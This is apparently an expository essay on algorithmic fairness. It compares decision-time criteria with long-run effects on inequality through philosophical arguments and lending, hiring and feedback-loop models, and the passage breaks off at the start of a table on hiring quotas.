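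They also show that a decision-time criterion can increase inequality within a group. In one group, workers' productivity is 0, 1, 2 or 3 in equal shares, and in the other it is 1 or 2 in equal shares. An employer hires everyone whose productivity is at least 1. The people hired average 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, which violates the criterion that hires from each group should be equally productive. The employer can comply by no longer hiring the less productive half of the second group. If welfare equals productivity plus 1 for having a job, its variance across both groups then rises from about 1.2 to 1.6. Nobody in the first group gains, so meeting the parity criterion is levelling down. The gap in average welfare stays at 0.25, because the second group's average falls from 2.5 to 2.0 while the first group's remains 2.25.

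Designing for group averages carries a similar risk. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that an institution achieves the best available trade-offs between its own interests and fairness to groups by using a separate threshold for each group. Some of these thresholds are upper limits, which means the institution selects people below the cut-off and passes over the strongest candidates. A bank could in principle meet a target for a group while refusing that group's safest borrowers.

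### Compounding injustice and patterned inequality

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) argues that an institution should care about disparities it didn't create because it has a reason not to make an earlier injustice worse. An institution compounds an injustice when it bases a decision on the injustice or its immediate effects, and the decision adds to the victim's harm. For example, a woman with an abusive partner is more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices by risk charges her more, and the abuse now costs her money as well. In another example, an employer rejects an applicant who lacks skills because she attended an unjustly underfunded school. The employer doesn't consider her school, but Hellman thinks it still bears some responsibility because it chose its hiring criteria in a society where schooling is unjust.

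Better data would not solve this problem, since Aliyah really does lack the skills. Different data may not solve it either, because discrimination that lowered a man's salary may also have damaged his credit history, his health and his chances of marrying. A lender that uses these predictors instead of salary may still be relying on the effects of the same injustice.

Hellman's principle gives a reason that other reasons can outweigh. She thinks that it is strong enough to stop the insurer from charging Amy more, but that in hiring it may help only candidates who fall just short. She also says the duty concerns the present, so it doesn't depend on whether the disadvantaged group ends up better off. Huq borrowed the word "compounding" from Hellman's earlier work but dropped the requirement that the disadvantage begin with an act of discrimination.

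Benjamin Eidelson, in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), doubts that compounding injustice is a distinct wrong. He imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner does badly because childhood abuse made him more prone to violence. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, and Eidelson thinks the state owes this man what it owes anyone who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous. He suspects that Hellman's examples trouble us for two other reasons. An insurer that profits from knowing about abuse seems to accept the abuse, and charging Amy more makes a badly off person worse off.

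Eidelson reports Hellman's reply that their intuitions may simply differ on this point. But her discussion of misfortune gives him some support. She leaves open whether institutions should also avoid compounding harms that no one wrongfully caused, such as growing up with relatives in prison. If they should, past injustice matters less, and her principle moves closer to a general duty not to add to the burdens of people who are already badly off.

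Eidelson instead looks at whether inequality is patterned, meaning that it follows a visible social trait such as race or gender. He argues that patterned inequality does more damage than the same amount of inequality scattered at random. Employers learn to treat the trait as a sign of ability. Where friendships and neighbourhoods divide by race, one person's setback also reduces the opportunities of people nearby. Stigma leads the public to accept the results as normal, which Eidelson illustrates by contrasting the American response to crack cocaine in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

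This objection applies even when predictions are accurate. If disadvantage has left fewer members of a group among the strongest performers, choosing the strongest performers preserves that disparity. Choosing those an algorithm predicts will be strongest tends to widen it, because strong candidates from the disadvantaged group have less in common with the typical high performer and so receive lower predictions.

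This argument supports a long-run test better than Hellman's does, because it concerns future effects and would apply even if the pattern had arisen innocently. It also makes the case for any particular measure depend on that measure's results. Eidelson gives the example of a bank whose cautious criteria approve very few Black applicants for mortgages. Looser criteria could set back the effort to reduce patterned inequality if they led many of the additional borrowers into foreclosure or bankruptcy. His argument would then favour the original criteria, despite their greater disparity in lending.

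### Judging an algorithm by its effect on inequality

Kasy and Abebe reach a similar position through welfare economics. They object that the leading fairness criteria define merit by the institution's own goal. If an employer could predict perfectly who would be productive, and hired purely for profit, everyone it hired from either group would be productive, so it would satisfy predictive parity. Kasy's later review gives the example of a company that refuses to promote two Black employees because an algorithm predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. An economist who defines bias as a departure from profit maximisation would find no bias in this decision.

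Kasy and Abebe propose measuring the algorithm's causal effect on people's outcomes. In one of their examples, half of each group is productive. Members of the advantaged group start with 1 unit of welfare and everyone else with 0, and a job adds 1. The employer receives a subsidy for hiring from the disadvantaged group, so it hires everyone except the unproductive members of the advantaged group. Average welfare is 1.5 in the advantaged group and 1 in the other. When the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires only productive workers. Predictive parity now holds, but the disadvantaged group's average falls to 0.5 and the gap doubles. A full account would also have to include whoever paid for the subsidy, whom the example leaves out.

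They apply the same method to the COMPAS data, estimating how long defendants would spend in jail under three sets of scores.

| | Share of higher-risk group who reoffend (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one point lower for Black defendants, one point higher for white | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 |
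| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 |

Kasy and Abebe conclude that inequality between and within racial groups grows at each step down the table, while predictive parity improves. Their figures only partly support this, because the racial gap nearly doubles at the first step but narrows slightly at the second. Inequality among defendants as a whole does rise sharply at the second step, where the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles of jail time widens from 25 days to 60. Some of the extra jail time may arise because their scenario gives every reoffender the maximum score of 10. The estimates also assume that, among defendants with the same recorded features, the score is unrelated to anything else that affects jail time, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

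A more basic limitation of their framework as a version of Huq's test is that it assumes each person's outcome depends only on how the institution treats that person. Kasy keeps this assumption in his review for simplicity, but it excludes the spillovers on which Huq's argument depends. The COMPAS exercise counts days in jail, but not the harm to defendants' children or the crimes that detention prevented, so it can't show whether Black Americans bear a net burden.

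Kasy and Abebe also ask who chooses the algorithm's objective. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) builds on their work by studying decision-makers whose own goal is to reduce inequality. A public agency might have that goal, but banks and employers usually don't, so a long-run test would have to come from someone with power over them.

### The case for judging decisions when they are made

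Each person has a claim about how an institution treats them now. Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, focuses on unfairness to individuals because of their group membership. He points out that someone could treat a person worse because of race while taking other actions that benefit that race overall. A test based on the group's net burden would miss the unfairness to that person. Hellman defends error rates out of much the same worry. Measuring over a longer period would not help, because the wrong is complete when the institution makes the decision.

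A regulator can also check a decision sooner than its long-term effects. Thresholds and selection rates are visible almost immediately. Error rates take longer, and ProPublica needed two years of arrest records to calculate them for COMPAS, but they are still based on recorded events. Measuring a long-run effect requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed. An institution could therefore excuse almost any bad result. With the policy that breaks even after seven years, it could say until then that the benefits were still to come.

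Finally, an institution controls only its own decisions. A bank can change its lending criteria, but it can't desegregate a city or fund its schools. Eidelson himself doubts that individual firms owe unlimited help. He thinks it would be an act of charity for a shop that normally opens wherever there is unmet demand to stay away so that a competitor could recover from a robbery. Competition also limits what one firm can do. Hellman notes that a single insurer that charged abuse victims ordinary rates and spread the cost over its other customers would probably lose business to its rivals, so a law binding all insurers may be necessary.

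Supporters of long-run tests have a good answer on responsibility, because they can hold a bank responsible for the difference its own rule makes, compared with another rule it could have used, without blaming it for the whole racial wealth gap. Kasy and Abebe's audit estimates a difference of this kind. The problem of excuses is harder to solve. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) proposes that decision-makers state their ethical goal, the metric they will use and the medium-term or long-term effects they expect. A court could go further and commit in advance to dropping a tool if jail time for Black defendants had not fallen by the third year. This would prevent the court from postponing the deadline, though its forecast might still be wrong.

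The individual's claim is the hardest to answer, because a better future for the group doesn't make up for that person's loss. Eidelson replies that treating every individual fairly can still reproduce a harmful pattern. That is a good reason to add a test of long-term effects, but not to give up the protection each person has now.

### One threshold for everyone

Many defenders of decision-time fairness would use a well-calibrated score with the same threshold for every group. Sharad Goel, who applies statistics to public policy, argued for something close to this in a talk whose abstract appears in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. He warned that the usual criteria, such as hiding race from an algorithm or equalising error rates, can harm the groups they are meant to protect. He thought calibration was desirable but did little to guarantee equitable decisions, and argued that it is often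 better to treat people who pose similar risks similarly. Huq cites work by Goel and Sam Corbett-Davies to show why a single threshold produces unequal error rates.

A single threshold is attractive because a court that uses one never jails one person while releasing another who poses a greater risk. In the earlier example with two risk bands, both ways of equalising the groups' rates treated people with the same score differently.

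Hedden supports the part of this view that concerns prediction. He argues that, of the statistical criteria in the literature, only calibration might be necessary for a predictive algorithm to be fair. In a version of his coin example, two rooms each contain 20 people, and each person holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. In room A, ten coins have a 90% chance and ten have a 10% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. The algorithm reads each mark and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. Half the coins in each room should land heads, so the base rates are equal, yet the expected false positive rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. Nobody could predict better from the marks, and it is hard to see how anyone has been unfair to the people in room B. In Hedden's own version, the algorithm violates every criterion he considers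 except calibration.

A reply to Hedden, summarised by its authors for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the other criteria are not necessary for every system but denies that his argument applies to most systems in use. The difference between coins and people seems important here, because a defendant's risk isn't printed on him and his score depends on which facts the designer chose to collect. A lender that looked only at applicants' neighbourhoods could have a calibrated score while refusing many reliable borrowers who live in poor areas. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also questions the special status of calibration in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. He argues that we don't think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

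Hedden also separates predictions from the decisions people base on them, and notes that an institution can use a fair predictor unfairly. He says only that different thresholds might be unfair. Huq could therefore accept everything Hedden says about calibration and still want two thresholds.

A court could avoid part of this dispute by raising the threshold for everyone. In the earlier example of a minor offence, the thresholds were 20% for the majority and 35% for the minority. A common threshold of 35% would remove the detentions that burden the minority, and the court would not need to record anyone's race. But it would also release majority defendants with risks between 20% and 35%, whose detention would have done more good than harm. For a defendant with a 30% risk, detention would prevent 30 units of expected harm from crime and cause 20 units of harm, so release would lose a net benefit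 of 10 units.

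## How one round of lending can help or harm the group it favours

A loan helps a borrower who repays it and hurts one who defaults. Lending more to a disadvantaged group can therefore leave that group worse off if enough of the extra borrowers default. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when this happens. They compared a bank that only maximizes profit with banks that must also satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity, and calculated how one round of loans from each would change the disadvantaged group's average credit score.

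### From a loan to a group's average score

In the model, π(x) is the share of a group with credit score x, ρ(x) is the chance that a person with that score repays, and τ(x) is the share of people with that score who get a loan. The bank's expected profit on a loan is

u(x) = ρ(x) × (gain if repaid) − (1 − ρ(x)) × (loss if not)

and the borrower's expected change in score is

Δ(x) = ρ(x) × (points for repaying) − (1 − ρ(x)) × (points lost by defaulting)

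The change in the group's mean score adds up the second quantity over everyone who gets a loan:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

People who are refused add nothing to the sum, because the model assumes that a refusal leaves their score alone.

Suppose that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150, and that the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If ρ is the borrower's chance of repaying, the expected change in score is 225ρ − 150, which is positive when ρ is above two-thirds. The bank's expected profit, as a multiple of what it earns on a repaid loan, is 5ρ − 4, which is positive only when ρ is above 0.8. A borrower whose chance of repaying is between two-thirds and 0.8 can therefore expect to gain points from a loan on which the bank expects to lose money.

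Group A, the disadvantaged group, has 100 members. Profit is in units of what the bank earns on one repaid loan.

| People in group A | Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit per loan | Borrower's expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 30 | 0.7 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −37.5 |

### The outcome curve

However many loans the bank makes, both the bank and the group do best if the loans go to the people with the highest scores. The selection rate therefore determines the result. Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome curve" for the graph of the group's mean change in score against the selection rate.

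| Share of group A that gets a loan | Change in group A's mean score | Bank's profit from group A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | +10 |
| 50% | +12.75 | −5 |
| 80% | +1.5 | −50 |
| 90% | −2.25 | −65 |

The curve rises and then falls because each new borrower is less likely to repay than the ones before. The profit-maximising rule lends to 20% of group A and raises the group's mean score by 10.5 points. Lending to between 20% and 56% of the group raises the mean score by more than that. Between 56% and 84%, the mean score still rises, but by less than 10.5 points, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Above 84%, the mean score falls, which they call active harm.

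The profit-maximising rule can't cause active harm in this model, because Liu and colleagues assume that any loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score.

### What parity and equal opportunity do

Under demographic parity, the bank must lend to the same share of each group, but it can choose whichever share is most profitable. Suppose 90% of people in group B have a 0.9 chance of repaying and the rest have a 0.5 chance. With no constraint, the bank lends to 90% of group B and 20% of group A.

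Under parity, the bank has to weigh its profits in one group against its losses in the other. Raising the common rate from 20% to 50% earns it 0.5 on each extra loan in group B and costs it 0.5 on each extra loan in group A, so this pays only if B is the larger group. Going from 50% to 90% loses the bank 1.5 on each extra loan in group A, so it pays only if B is more than three times as large as A. The same reasoning, with true positive rates in place of selection rates, gives the results for equal opportunity.

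| Group A's share of the population | Parity: share of A that gets loans | Parity: change in A's mean score | Equal opportunity: share of A that gets loans | Equal opportunity: change in A's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | +10.5 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 50% | +12.75 | 50% | +12.75 |
| 22% | 90% | −2.25 | 50% | +12.75 |
| 18% | 90% | −2.25 | 93% | −3.2 |

The danger is greater when the disadvantaged group, group A, is small, because bad loans to its members then cost the bank little and let it keep its profitable business with group B. Liu and colleagues prove that if the bank would lend to group B at a rate that would harm group A, parity causes active harm whenever group A is a small enough part of the population. They prove a similar result for equal opportunity.

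When group A is the majority, parity does not help it, because the bank meets the requirement by cutting its lending to group B from 90% to 20%. Someone who judges rules by the gap in mean scores between the groups might still approve, because that gap stays the same under parity but would grow by about 37 points with no constraint. Liu and colleagues judge each rule by group A's own score, so on their measure this levelling down is neither good nor bad.

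Neither criterion is always safer for group A. Liu and colleagues find settings where parity causes harm and equal opportunity brings improvement, and settings where the reverse happens. They also identify one case in which equal opportunity is more cautious. The groups' score distributions must have the same shape, with group A's shifted downwards, and the chance of repaying must rise linearly with the score. If lending to everyone above group A's mean would not lower that mean, equal opportunity brings improvement wherever parity does, and also in some settings where parity causes active harm.

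Equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and A is the disadvantaged one. In group A, 40% of people have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 60% have a 0.1 chance. In group B, half have a 0.9 chance and half have a 0.7 chance. A bank that only wants profit lends to 40% of group A and 50% of group B. Those loans reach 86% of the people in group A who would repay, but only 56% of those in group B, where many people who are likely to repay fall just below the bank's threshold. The most profitable way to equalise these two percentages is to cut lending to group A to about 26%. Group A's mean score then rises by about 14 points instead of 21. Liu and colleagues attribute this result to high inequality within the disadvantaged group. Parity never has this effect if the bank would otherwise lend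 to a larger share of group B.

A regulator could also penalise the gap in lending rates without requiring the bank to close it. Liu and colleagues show that as the penalty grows, the bank moves from the profit-maximising rule towards full parity. In the first example, with group A at 22% of the population, a moderate penalty would lead the bank to lend to 50% of group A, the best possible result for that group, and still to 90% of group B. A penalty about three times the minimum needed to reach that result would raise lending to group A to 90% and cause active harm, so the regulator would need a good estimate of the outcome curve.

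### When the bank underestimates a group

The case for parity is stronger if the bank's scores are too low for the disadvantaged group. Suppose the 30 people in group A whom the bank rates at 0.7 really have a 0.9 chance of repaying. The bank makes the same loans as before under each rule. The profit-maximising rule still lends to 20% of the group and raises its mean score by 10.5 points. But parity, which lends to 90%, now raises the mean score by 11.25 points instead of lowering it by 2.25, so it helps the group more than the profit-maximising rule does.

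Liu and colleagues prove that if a bank underestimates group A's scores, it lends less to the group under both the profit-maximising rule and parity. The same holds for equal opportunity under a further condition on the errors. A rule that raises lending to the group is then less likely to raise it too far. Correcting the scores, where the bank can, would be a better remedy than parity, because parity also extends loans to the 40 people who really do have only an even chance of repaying.

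### The test on credit scores from 2003

Liu and colleagues applied the model to a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which the US Federal Reserve had published in a report to Congress. They calculated a repayment rate for each score, on a scale of 300 to 850, from data on whether each person fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the following 18 to 24 months. They compared Black and white borrowers, setting their shares of the population at 18% and 82%, and assumed the same gain of 75 points and loss of 150.

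When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity raised it by about as much as the profit-maximising rule did. When the bank lost ten times as much, it was more cautious under every rule, and none caused active harm. Liu and colleagues note that fairness criteria may do better in this setting, because a very cautious bank turns away many people who would benefit from a loan.

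The scores and repayment rates are real, but the changes in score are assumptions. Nobody tracked how loans affected these borrowers, and the results are sensitive to the figures chosen. In the example, if a default lowered a score by 100 points instead of 150, lending to 90% of group A would raise its mean score by 13.25 points, compared with 11.5 under the profit-maximising rule. The simulation is good evidence that parity can harm the group it favours, but much weaker evidence that it would have harmed Black borrowers in 2003.

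### Aiming at the outcome directly

A bank that knows the outcome curve can aim directly at helping the group, without using parity as a proxy. Liu and colleagues propose that the bank maximise the improvement in group A's mean score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. It does this by lending up to the peak of the outcome curve, or as far towards it as the profit limit allows.

In the example, each loan to a person with a 0.7 chance of repaying costs the bank an average of 0.5 units of profit. If the bank may give up 5 units, it can make ten of these loans. It then lends to 30% of group A, and the group's mean score rises by 11.25 points. If it may give up 15 units, it can lend to 50% of the group, where the gain is largest. A larger budget would not lead to more lending, because further loans would hurt the borrowers as well as the bank. Lending to group B is the same in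 every case.

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, extended this idea to cases where the institution has to estimate both profit and welfare. Each applicant gets a profit score p and a welfare score w, and the institution selects everyone for whom

(1 − α) × p + α × w ≥ 0

where α is the weight on welfare. Suppose 75 points of credit score count as one unit of welfare. Then a borrower with a 0.7 chance of repaying has p = −0.5 and w = 0.1, and gets a loan only if α is at least 5/6. A borrower with a 0.5 chance never gets one, since both scores are negative. Rolf and colleagues also show that the damage from bad estimates can't exceed the average error in each score, weighted in the same way. An institution that puts most of the weight on welfare therefore depends mainly on its welfare estimates, which are usually the harder ones to get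 right.

A group's average can also rise while some of its members lose heavily. When the bank extends loans to the 30 people with a 0.7 chance of repaying, about 21 of them gain 75 points each and about nine lose 150. The group's mean rises by only 2.25 points, which may not be worth nine more defaults. Liu and colleagues suggest studying the variance of outcomes and the effects on individuals next.

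### Do the assumptions hold?

Liu and colleagues admit that a refused application can lower a credit score, but think a default lowers it much more. *FairSense* (2025) describes how the effect of a refusal could grow, since a rejected applicant may apply to several other lenders and each credit check lowers the score further. In the example, parity, which lends to 90% of group A, leaves the group better off than the profit-maximising rule, which lends to 20%, only if a refusal lowers a score by more than about 18 points. Refusal can also harm people in ways that credit scores don't measure. Schwöbel and Remmers point out that a bank can be highly accurate by lending only to the wealthy, and so never give people from poorer families the chance to invest in a business.

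There is good experimental evidence on what applicants lose when they are refused a loan. For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) worked with a South African company that made small four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. Loan officers divided the applicants they had rejected into hopeless and marginal cases, and a computer then randomly selected some of the marginal ones for approval. The sample was 787 people, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. The officers approved only 53% of those selected, so the researchers compared everyone assigned to approval with everyone assigned to rejection.

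Six to twelve months later, the people assigned to approval were more likely to have kept their jobs. They had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry, though they also reported more stress and depression. After 15 to 27 months they were more likely to have a credit score, but the loans had made no difference to the score itself. Refusal therefore harmed applicants in ways that mostly would not have shown up in their credit scores.

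The experiment also supports the assumption that banks are stricter than borrowers' interests require, so that lending a little below a lender's current threshold can help borrowers. The company's managers suspected that their branches were too cautious, and the extra loans do seem to have made money, though less than the company's usual loans. The experiment excluded the hopeless cases, so it provides no evidence about lending far below the threshold.

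The assumption may fail at high interest rates. The South African company charged 11.75% of the original loan each month, or 47% over four months. If it lost the whole loan on each default and had no other costs, it would break even at a repayment chance of about 0.68, close to the two-thirds at which borrowers break even in the example. A lender that earned more on a repaid loan than it lost on a default would break even at a repayment chance below 0.5. It would lend to everyone in group A and lower the group's mean score by 6 points, so the profit-maximising rule itself would cause active harm.

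Even a borrower who can manage a loan may end up with a lower credit score. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2021), in *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness*, studied applicants to a high-cost British lender. Taking a loan from it did not affect how well they repaid their debts, but it lowered their credit scores and reduced their later borrowing from banks. These reductions did not occur among applicants whom lenders already regarded as high risk. This is a feature feedback loop, in which a person's record worsens without any change in how likely they are to repay.

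Finally, the model covers a single round. Liu and colleagues defend this by saying that designers usually know when they will next review a system, and that over longer periods changes in the economy may matter more than the bank's decisions. But measuring over a short period can be misleading. Chava, Paradkar and Zhang compared Americans who borrowed through online lending marketplaces with neighbours who had similar credit histories but had failed to get credit from banks. The borrowers' credit scores rose by 21 points more at first, but over the next two years the borrowers were 96% more likely to default. The two groups may have differed in ways that a credit history doesn't show, so the loans may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone who stopped measuring after the first few months would have counted the loans as a success.

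### When a fairer rule also helps the lender

So far, every loan below the bank's threshold has cost it money. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, show that the cost can disappear when borrowers come back for another loan. In their model, a lender chooses its thresholds to minimise

(1 − λ) × (lender's loss) + λ × (unfairness)

where λ, the fairness weight, runs from 0 to 1. Scores then change much as they do in the model of Liu and colleagues, and the lender applies the same thresholds to the changed population. Valdrighi and colleagues ask when a higher fairness weight would have been at least as good for both the lender and fairness in this later round, and better for one of them.

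Whether one round of lending helps or harms the group it favours depends on borrowers at the lender's break-even point. Suppose a bank expects neither profit nor loss on a borrower with a 0.8 chance of repaying. Suppose also that repaying would raise that chance to 0.88, giving the bank an expected profit of 0.4 on the next loan. If the borrower defaults, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. The first loan therefore adds an expected future profit of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, while refusing it earns the bank nothing in either round. The same argument works for people just below the break-even point, because the expected loss on their first loan is tiny. A lender that gives fairness no weight therefore earns less than it could, even if profit is its only goal.

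The argument is weaker for applicants with a lower chance of repaying. If that chance is 0.75, the bank can expect to lose 0.25 on the first loan. If repayment again raises the chance by 0.08, the bank can expect to earn back only about 0.11 on the next loan. Valdrighi and colleagues compare lenders' losses only in the later round, so they leave out the first loan's 0.25 loss. Over both rounds, the bank in this example would break even at a repayment chance of about 0.77. Their result strongly supports lending somewhat below the usual threshold, but it can overstate how far below a lender would want to go.

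The Rawlsian definition of unfairness is the burden on whichever group is worse off, such as its rejection rate. The egalitarian definition is the difference between the two groups' burdens. A lender can reduce that difference by rejecting more people from the advantaged group, but this doesn't help the worse-off group, so a lender using the Rawlsian definition never raises either group's approval threshold. The extra rejections can hurt the lender because the people it rejects are often good borrowers who would have become better ones. Under the egalitarian definition, the lender therefore profits from a fairer rule only if its gains from the disadvantaged group exceed its losses from the advantaged group.

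Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with the same Federal Reserve credit data, simulating 500,000 applicants, of whom 12% were Black. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned, and a refusal lowered the applicant's score by 50 points. The Rawlsian and egalitarian versions both lowered the threshold for Black applicants. The Rawlsian version left the threshold for white applicants at about 600, and moderate fairness weights reduced the lender's later losses. The egalitarian version raised the white threshold to 700 at a fairness weight of about 0.4. Because most applicants were white, the lender did best under this version with no weight on fairness.

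The Rawlsian results also depended on how much borrowers gained from repaying.

| Points gained by repaying | Smallest fairness weight that no fairer rule beats | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The thresholds are easier to interpret than the weights, which depend on how the researchers scaled the two objectives.

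These results are compatible with the finding that parity can cause harm, because the two papers measure different things. In this test, Valdrighi and colleagues measure the burden on applicants by counting rejections. Someone who gets a loan, defaults and loses 150 points counts as no worse off than someone the lender refused, if both are refused the next time. A rule can therefore become fairer on this measure while the group's mean score falls. They acknowledge this, and calculate that if repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150, a loan lowers a borrower's expected score when the chance of repaying is below two-thirds. The lender in their test breaks even when that chance is about 0.83, so the loans most likely to help everyone go to people whose chance of repaying is between two-thirds and 0.83.

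The lender can even appear to gain because its borrowers have declined. This happens when the lender's loss measures accuracy, so that refusing someone who would have repaid counts as a mistake, just as lending to someone who defaults does. Suppose each kind of mistake counts as a loss of 1, and an applicant has an even chance of repaying. The lender's expected loss is 0.5 whether it lends or refuses. Now suppose that it lends, that repaying would leave the borrower's chance of repaying the next loan at 0.5, and that defaulting would cut that chance to 0.2. After a default, the lender can refuse the next application with an expected loss of only 0.2, because another default has become easier to predict. Averaged over both outcomes, its expected loss on the next application falls from 0.5 to 0.35.

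Valdrighi and colleagues found this effect in the credit data when they assumed that scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the fairness weight increased, Black applicants became less likely to repay, and the lender's accuracy improved. When they counted only profits and losses on loans made, the lender never gained from this decline. The danger is therefore greatest when someone judges a lending algorithm by its accuracy across all applicants, including those it turned down.

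## How repeated decisions change who applies and who invests

People can respond to a decision rule by no longer applying, or by deciding that preparing for the next application isn't worth the effort. The lending models leave out both responses, and either one changes the applicant pool in the next round. Over many rounds, a small difference between groups can grow large or disappear.

### When badly served users leave

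Developers usually train software such as speech recognition to make the fewest errors on average. A small group has little effect on the average, so the software often works badly for people with minority accents. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when those people quit. They stop supplying data, so the next version works even worse for their group, and more of its members quit.

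Let N be the number of users in a group, R their average loss (a measure of how badly the system serves them), ν(R) the share who stay, and b the number of newcomers. Then

N(next round) = ν(R) × N + b

and the developer retrains the system on whoever is using it.

In Hashimoto and colleagues' simplest example, the system must give everyone the same number. One group wants +1, the other wants −1, and a user's loss is the square of the distance between the number they want and the number they get. If the groups are equal in size, 0 gives the lowest average loss, and everyone has a loss of 1. They set the share of users who stay each round at e^(−R), where R is the loss, so 37% stay in this case. With 1,000 newcomers per group in each round, both groups settle at about 1,580 users.

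This fair balance is unstable. Suppose the first group happens to make up 51% of users. The best average answer moves to 0.02, so the first group keeps 38.3% of its users and the second keeps 35.3%. The first group's lead grows by about 10% each round until the system gives it exactly what it wants. The second group then loses 98% of its users every round and consists almost entirely of newcomers.

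Whether a small lead grows depends on how many users stay and how strongly they react to bad service. In this example, the lead is multiplied each round by

share who stay + 2 × (fall in that share per unit of loss)

which is 0.37 + 2 × 0.37 = 1.10. Oddly, more impatient users can make the system fairer. If the share who stay were e^(−2R), only 14% would remain each round and the multiplier would be 0.68, so the lead would die out. Most users would be newcomers, and these arrive in equal numbers. That is a generous assumption, since people who hear that a product doesn't work for them may never sign up.

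The damage can take a long time to appear. In one of their simulations, a single rule could classify both groups accurately, but the rule that suited one group best was right only half the time for the other. The groups started out equal in size, with similar accuracy for each. On most runs, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, so an audit after 100 rounds would probably have found little wrong.

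### Limiting the worst-off group's loss

Hashimoto and colleagues propose training the system to do well for any group above a chosen minimum size, without knowing who belongs to which group. The developer picks the smallest share of users worth protecting, and the method minimises the worst average loss that any reweighting of the data, within a limit set by that share, could produce. In practice, training ignores everyone whose loss is below a cut-off η and concentrates on the rest:

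minimise the average of [max(loss − η, 0)]²

Suppose 90% of users want −1, 10% want +1, and loss is the absolute distance instead of the squared distance. Ordinary training gives everyone −1, while the new method gives an answer close to 0.

A limit on loss can also keep a group's share of users from falling below a given level. Suppose a group makes up 30% of newcomers, and no group keeps more than 90% of its users each round. If the group starts with more than 20% of all users, it will stay above 20% as long as it keeps at least 85% of its members each round. The developer therefore needs to keep the group's loss low enough for that many to stay, though Hashimoto and colleagues admit that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

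The researchers tested the method on autocomplete software. They paid 1,000 online workers to retype tweets written in either African-American English or Standard American English, then asked whether they would keep using the software. With the method, the share who said yes rose from 70% to 85% for African-American English and fell only slightly for Standard American English. This is good evidence that the method improves the service, but weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because the researchers assigned workers to a dialect and simulated later rounds from their answers.

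Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for loans, admissions or criminal justice. The people with the highest losses may not be the group that has suffered discrimination, and bad data can look like a neglected minority. A long-run test of racial disparities would still require data on people's race.

### Low expectations that confirm themselves

A group can also fall behind while all its members keep applying. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) showed that even when groups are equally able, low expectations of one group can lead its members to train less, which then seems to justify those expectations.

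Workers decide whether to train before they meet an employer. The employer can't see who has trained, but sees each worker's group and test result, which is a pass, a fail or unclear. Suppose 70% of trained workers pass, 80% of untrained workers fail, and the rest of both get unclear results. A promotion is worth 0.9 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The employer loses three times as much by promoting an untrained worker as it gains by promoting a trained one. The employer therefore expects to lose by promoting people with unclear results unless at least two-thirds of their group has trained.

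Employers distrust group A and trust group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employers promote workers with unclear results | No | Yes |
| Trained worker's chance of promotion | 70% | 100% |
| Untrained worker's chance of promotion | 0% | 20% |
| Gain in that chance from training | 70 points | 80 points |
| Share who train | 63% | 72% |
| Share promoted | 44% | 78% |

A worker trains if the cost is less than 0.9 times the gain in the chance of promotion, so 63% of group A and 72% of group B train. Both figures match what employers believed. If employers had trusted group A, 72% of its members would have trained, and that belief would have been correct too. One employer can't fix this, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet.

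Requiring employers to treat workers with the same test results the same way would solve the problem in this model. Coate and Loury set that remedy aside because a regulator rarely sees everything an employer uses to judge a worker. The objection is weaker when the decision depends only on a recorded score and a fixed threshold, since a regulator can inspect both.

### Two results of a hiring quota

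Coate and Loury therefore studied a quota that forces employers to promote the same share of each group. In the example, the quota's effect depends on the size of group A. The table shows what share of each new cohort trains if workers expect to be treated as the previous cohort was.

| | A is 5% of workers: A / B | A is 50% of workers: A / B |
|---|---|---|
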